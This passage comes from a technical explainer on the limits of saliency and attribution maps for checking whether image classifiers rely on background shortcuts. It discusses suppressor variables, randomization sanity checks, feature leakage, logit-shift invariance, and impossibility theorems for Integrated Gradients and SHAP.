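The map can be defended as correct, since the model's formula does subtract the background. But *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the label, and argues that only features related to the label in this way should count as important. Haufe and colleagues require the same, because people use maps to look for faults in the data and the model. According to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), attribution methods in practice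 don't distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, the kind of feature that makes a shortcut.

Haufe and colleagues recommend the Pattern method, which relates the model's output to each feature separately. In the two-pixel example, the output equals the label, which varies with the object pixel but not the background pixel, so Pattern assigns all the relevance to the object. PatternLocal extends the idea to non-linear models. However, such methods can make the opposite error. In the Waterbirds training set, water goes with waterbirds 95% of the time, so the output of a model that looked only at the bird would still be correlated with water. For this question, it is therefore better to compute Pattern on data in which bird and background are independent.

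### Maps that follow the picture more than the model

A saliency map that mostly reflects the image will change little when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by erasing what Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, had learned. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back, and compared the new maps with the original ones after each step.

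Randomizing the network changed the Gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. For Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on how the maps were compared. Their maps of a junco, a small songbird, still showed the bird's outline after several steps of randomization, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when only absolute values were compared. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

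In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, but its Integrated Gradients maps still showed the digit in each picture clearly. The researchers warn that an analyst might mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

Multiplying by the input explains part of this, since a black background coded as 0 gets no relevance even if the gradients are random. Edges have a different cause, which Adebayo and colleagues derived for a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$ whose positive outputs are added up. The gradient at a pixel is

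$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. On a smooth lake, the filter gives the same output everywhere, so $a$ is constant and all pixels get the same gradient. At the edge of a mallard, $a$ is 1 on some sides of the pixel and 0 on others, so the gradient differs from its surroundings. A filter with random weights would therefore outline the mallard.

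Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that these results may come from the choice of pictures. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, a trained network should highlight it, and an untrained one may well do so too, so we can learn little about the method from similar maps. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the right answer depended on only one of two things in view. In one task, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the espresso's group of classes. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy.

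Before fine-tuning, the maps highlighted both photographs. Afterwards, they highlighted only the espresso, with both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient, so they passed this small before-and-after test. The evidence consists of example pictures, but it suggests that even a method that fails the weight test can distinguish two cues in different places.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the weight test on different grounds. A method that returned fresh random noise for every model would get an almost perfect score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Plain gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why they passed. In an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the model's behaviour much better than the gradient did, although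 Guided Backpropagation had failed the weight test.

Binder and colleagues also show that random weights leave much of a network's behaviour intact. In a ResNet, connections that skip a layer carry the signal past it. When the researchers randomised one layer near the output of a ResNet-34, the logits stayed correlated with the original ones and the LRP maps hardly changed, as they should when the logits are similar. Even without skip connections, strong activations tend to stay influential. By their theorem, if one group of activations is at least five times as strong as another group of the same size, the chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more to a unit's positive output is at most about 6%.

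Some researchers conclude that the weight test, which checks whether a saliency map changes when the model's weights are randomized, should only be used to show whether the weights affect a map at all, not to rank methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the maps changed for every method it tried that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified, so the test is easy to pass. Debiasing changes a network far less than randomizing its weights does, so a method can pass and still miss the effect of debiasing.

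### Relevance where the object could have been

Gradients can highlight a part of the picture that doesn't contain the object, because the object appears there in other pictures. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) demonstrated this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which each picture has two blocks, one above the other. One block has a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other has a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is on top in half of the pictures.

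The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and their answers almost never changed when the experimenters blanked out the uninformative block, so they didn't need that block. The gradient maps still highlighted both blocks. In a control dataset where the digit was always on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

A model with one number per block shows how this happens. Let the digit be +1 or −1, let the uninformative pattern be 0, and let the logit be

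$$z = \text{top} + \text{bottom}$$

When the digit is in the top block, that block contributes the entire logit. But the gradient is 1 for both blocks, because a digit in the bottom block would have counted just as much. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage and proved that it can occur in an extremely wide network with one hidden layer. If the signal can appear in any of five of the ten blocks, all five get the same gradient, so the block that holds the signal gets only 20% of the relevance.

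The gradient is right about the model's sensitivity, since inserting a digit into the uninformative block would change the answer. But in bird pictures, this means the background can keep some relevance even after debiasing fully succeeds, in places where other pictures have a bird. Input times gradient avoids the problem in the small model because the pattern's value is 0, but a real forest is not coded as 0.

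Shah and colleagues also looked for a similar problem in ordinary photographs. They trained new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients or only those with the smallest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on ten broad ImageNet classes, the networks trained on the smallest-gradient pixels were more accurate when less than 40% of each picture was left. This experiment measures how much information the pixels contain about the class, which is not quite the same as what the original network used.

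Adversarial training removed most of the leakage, and the gradients of the resulting networks highlighted only the digit. However, in Moayeri and colleagues' noise tests, adversarially trained ResNets were relatively more sensitive to the background than ordinary ones. A researcher who compared gradient maps before and after adversarial training might see the highlighting move onto the bird even as the model came to depend more on the background.

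### Different maps for the same predictions

A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can therefore add any function $g(x)$ of the picture to all the logits $f_i(x)$ without changing a single prediction:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

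Adding the same function $g$ to every logit changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of $g$ but leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Consider a model that ignores the bird, with a "waterbird" logit equal to the background value and a "landbird" logit equal to minus that value. A gradient map of the waterbird logit assigns nothing to the object. Adding 9 × object to both logits makes the waterbird logit's gradient 9 for the object and 1 for the background, so the object's share rises from 0% to 90%, while the model still decides by the background alone. More generally, a model's maps can be altered without altering its predictions.

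Ordinary training does not constrain such a shared term, so it is surprising that gradient maps look as sensible as they do. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also measures how typical a picture is of its class. A gradient map would then highlight the pixels that make the picture look like a typical waterbird, whether or not the decision depends on them. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an added loss that made the logits better measures of typicality. The gradient maps became clearer, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Making the logits worse measures of typicality made the maps less clear.

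The simplest remedy is again to explain the difference between the two logits. In the example, it is 2 × background with or without the added term, so its map puts nothing on the object. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) recommends gradients of the probabilities instead. For two classes, where $p$ is the probability of "waterbird", these are

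$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p\,(1 - p)\, \frac{\partial (f_1 - f_2)}{\partial x}$$

The object's share of the attribution is the same as for the difference, but the amounts of attribution shrink as the model becomes more confident. They fall by a factor of 25 when $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, which could be mistaken for the background becoming much less relevant. Srinivas and Fleuret also advise running pixel-removal tests on probabilities or accuracy, because a shared term distorts the logits in those tests too.

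An attribution map can change with the way pixel values are encoded, even when the model's answers stay the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give identical answers, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other using values from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps are the same. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives different maps, because zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second. The maps match when both networks use a black reference image.

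Retraining can also produce a different model that performs equally well. When bird and background nearly always occur together, one network may depend more on the bird and another more on the background, with the same training accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts the bird first for one network and the background first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete ranking can't contain ties. For a before-and-after test, faithfulness matters more than stability, which is another reason to use several seeds.

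### A theorem about Integrated Gradients and SHAP

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its relevance scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the reference. It is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's relevance depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

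The theorem concerns a user who wants to tell two behaviours apart, for instance whether the output responds to a feature or ignores it within some range around its present value. The user may apply any rule to the relevance scores. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising a model that responds, and specificity is the probability of recognising one that doesn't, each in the worst case over all possible models. Under two assumptions,

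$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

No rule can guarantee more than 50% on both, which a coin toss already achieves. This result assumes that the reference includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that behave in the given way inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it, which is true of neural networks of moderate size.

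The reason is easiest to see for a model that adds a contribution from the bird to one from the background. With a black reference, both methods must give the forest a relevance equal to its contribution minus that of black. Here are three possible models:

| Model | Contribution of black | Of forest | Of lake | Relevance of the forest | Change when a lake replaces the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
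| A | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map is based on comparing the forest with black, but the user wants to compare the forest with a lake. Models B and C get the same relevance for the forest, so the score can't show that only B would respond differently to a lake. Model A has high relevance on the forest but would respond to a lake in exactly the same way.

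Using the lake picture as the reference would fix this. The background's relevance for the three models would be 0, −4 and 0, which matches their behaviour. This is consistent with the theorem because the reference now lies inside the range in question. But in this example, the relevance is just the difference between the model's outputs on the two pictures, which anyone can get by running the model twice.

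The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model, but it does not prove that the maps of ordinarily trained networks are useless, since training may rarely produce models whose maps mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. In a family of simple curves, the sign of the relevance disagreed with the direction of the model's response at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all predicted the effects about as well as guessing. On tabular data with about ten features, the last three sometimes did much better.

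Single pixels are a severe test because a background such as a forest covers thousands of them, and errors that swamp one pixel's score may average out over a region. The theorem does extend to groups of features, but the experiments don't show how well a map's total score for the background would predict the effect of swapping it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives more encouraging results for groups. It proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions if the features are correlated, and that scores for groups of features can succeed.

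Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. If its output can't change faster than $L$ times the feature, $n$ runs with randomly chosen values can detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$ with a sensitivity of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and without false alarms. For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give 92%. For ten pixels that may vary together, they estimate about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. It is therefore impossible to check every conceivable change to a background in this way. Replacing a few hundred forests with lakes is a much narrower question, and it takes only two runs per bird.

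### Location is not content

Even a perfectly accurate map only assigns relevance to places. Each pixel of a mallard helps to determine its colour, texture and outline, so a map can't indicate which of these the model used. Suppose the object has two pixels, $a$ and $b$. One model computes $a + b$, which measures brightness, and another computes $a - b$, which measures contrast. The absolute gradient is 1 for both pixels in both models, and all of it falls on the object. But if both pixels brighten by 2, the first model's logit rises by 4 and the second's doesn't change. The signs of the gradients differ between these two models, but the object share doesn't depend on where in the object they differ, and few people could read plumage colour from the gradient signs of thousands of pixels.

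A shortcut can lie entirely inside the object mask, like plumage colour or the fur colour of the cats and dogs in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Detecting it would require editing the animal in the image, for instance by recolouring it or reducing it to a silhouette.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of location scores in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. Many models can detect the same object from different pixels, but a score that rewards a map for marking the "correct" region judges all their maps against the same target. Their alternative, AXE, checks how well the features an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output. It is designed for tables of data, where a column such as age has a meaning of its own. Because a single pixel has no such meaning, AXE would not reveal whether a classifier used shape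 or colour.

Some shortcuts affect the whole image rather than a particular region. Suppose the photographs of waterbirds have a blue cast, which adds 3 to the blue value of every pixel. One model takes its logit from the blue value of a background pixel, and another from that of an object pixel. Their object shares are 0% and 100%, yet removing the cast lowers both logits by 3. If debiasing turned the first model into the second, it would look like a complete success in the maps, but the model would still rely on the cast. The same applies to a blur over the entire picture. Clark and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment on lightness by adding up relevance for each colour channel rather than each region, but that only works if someone already suspects the channel.
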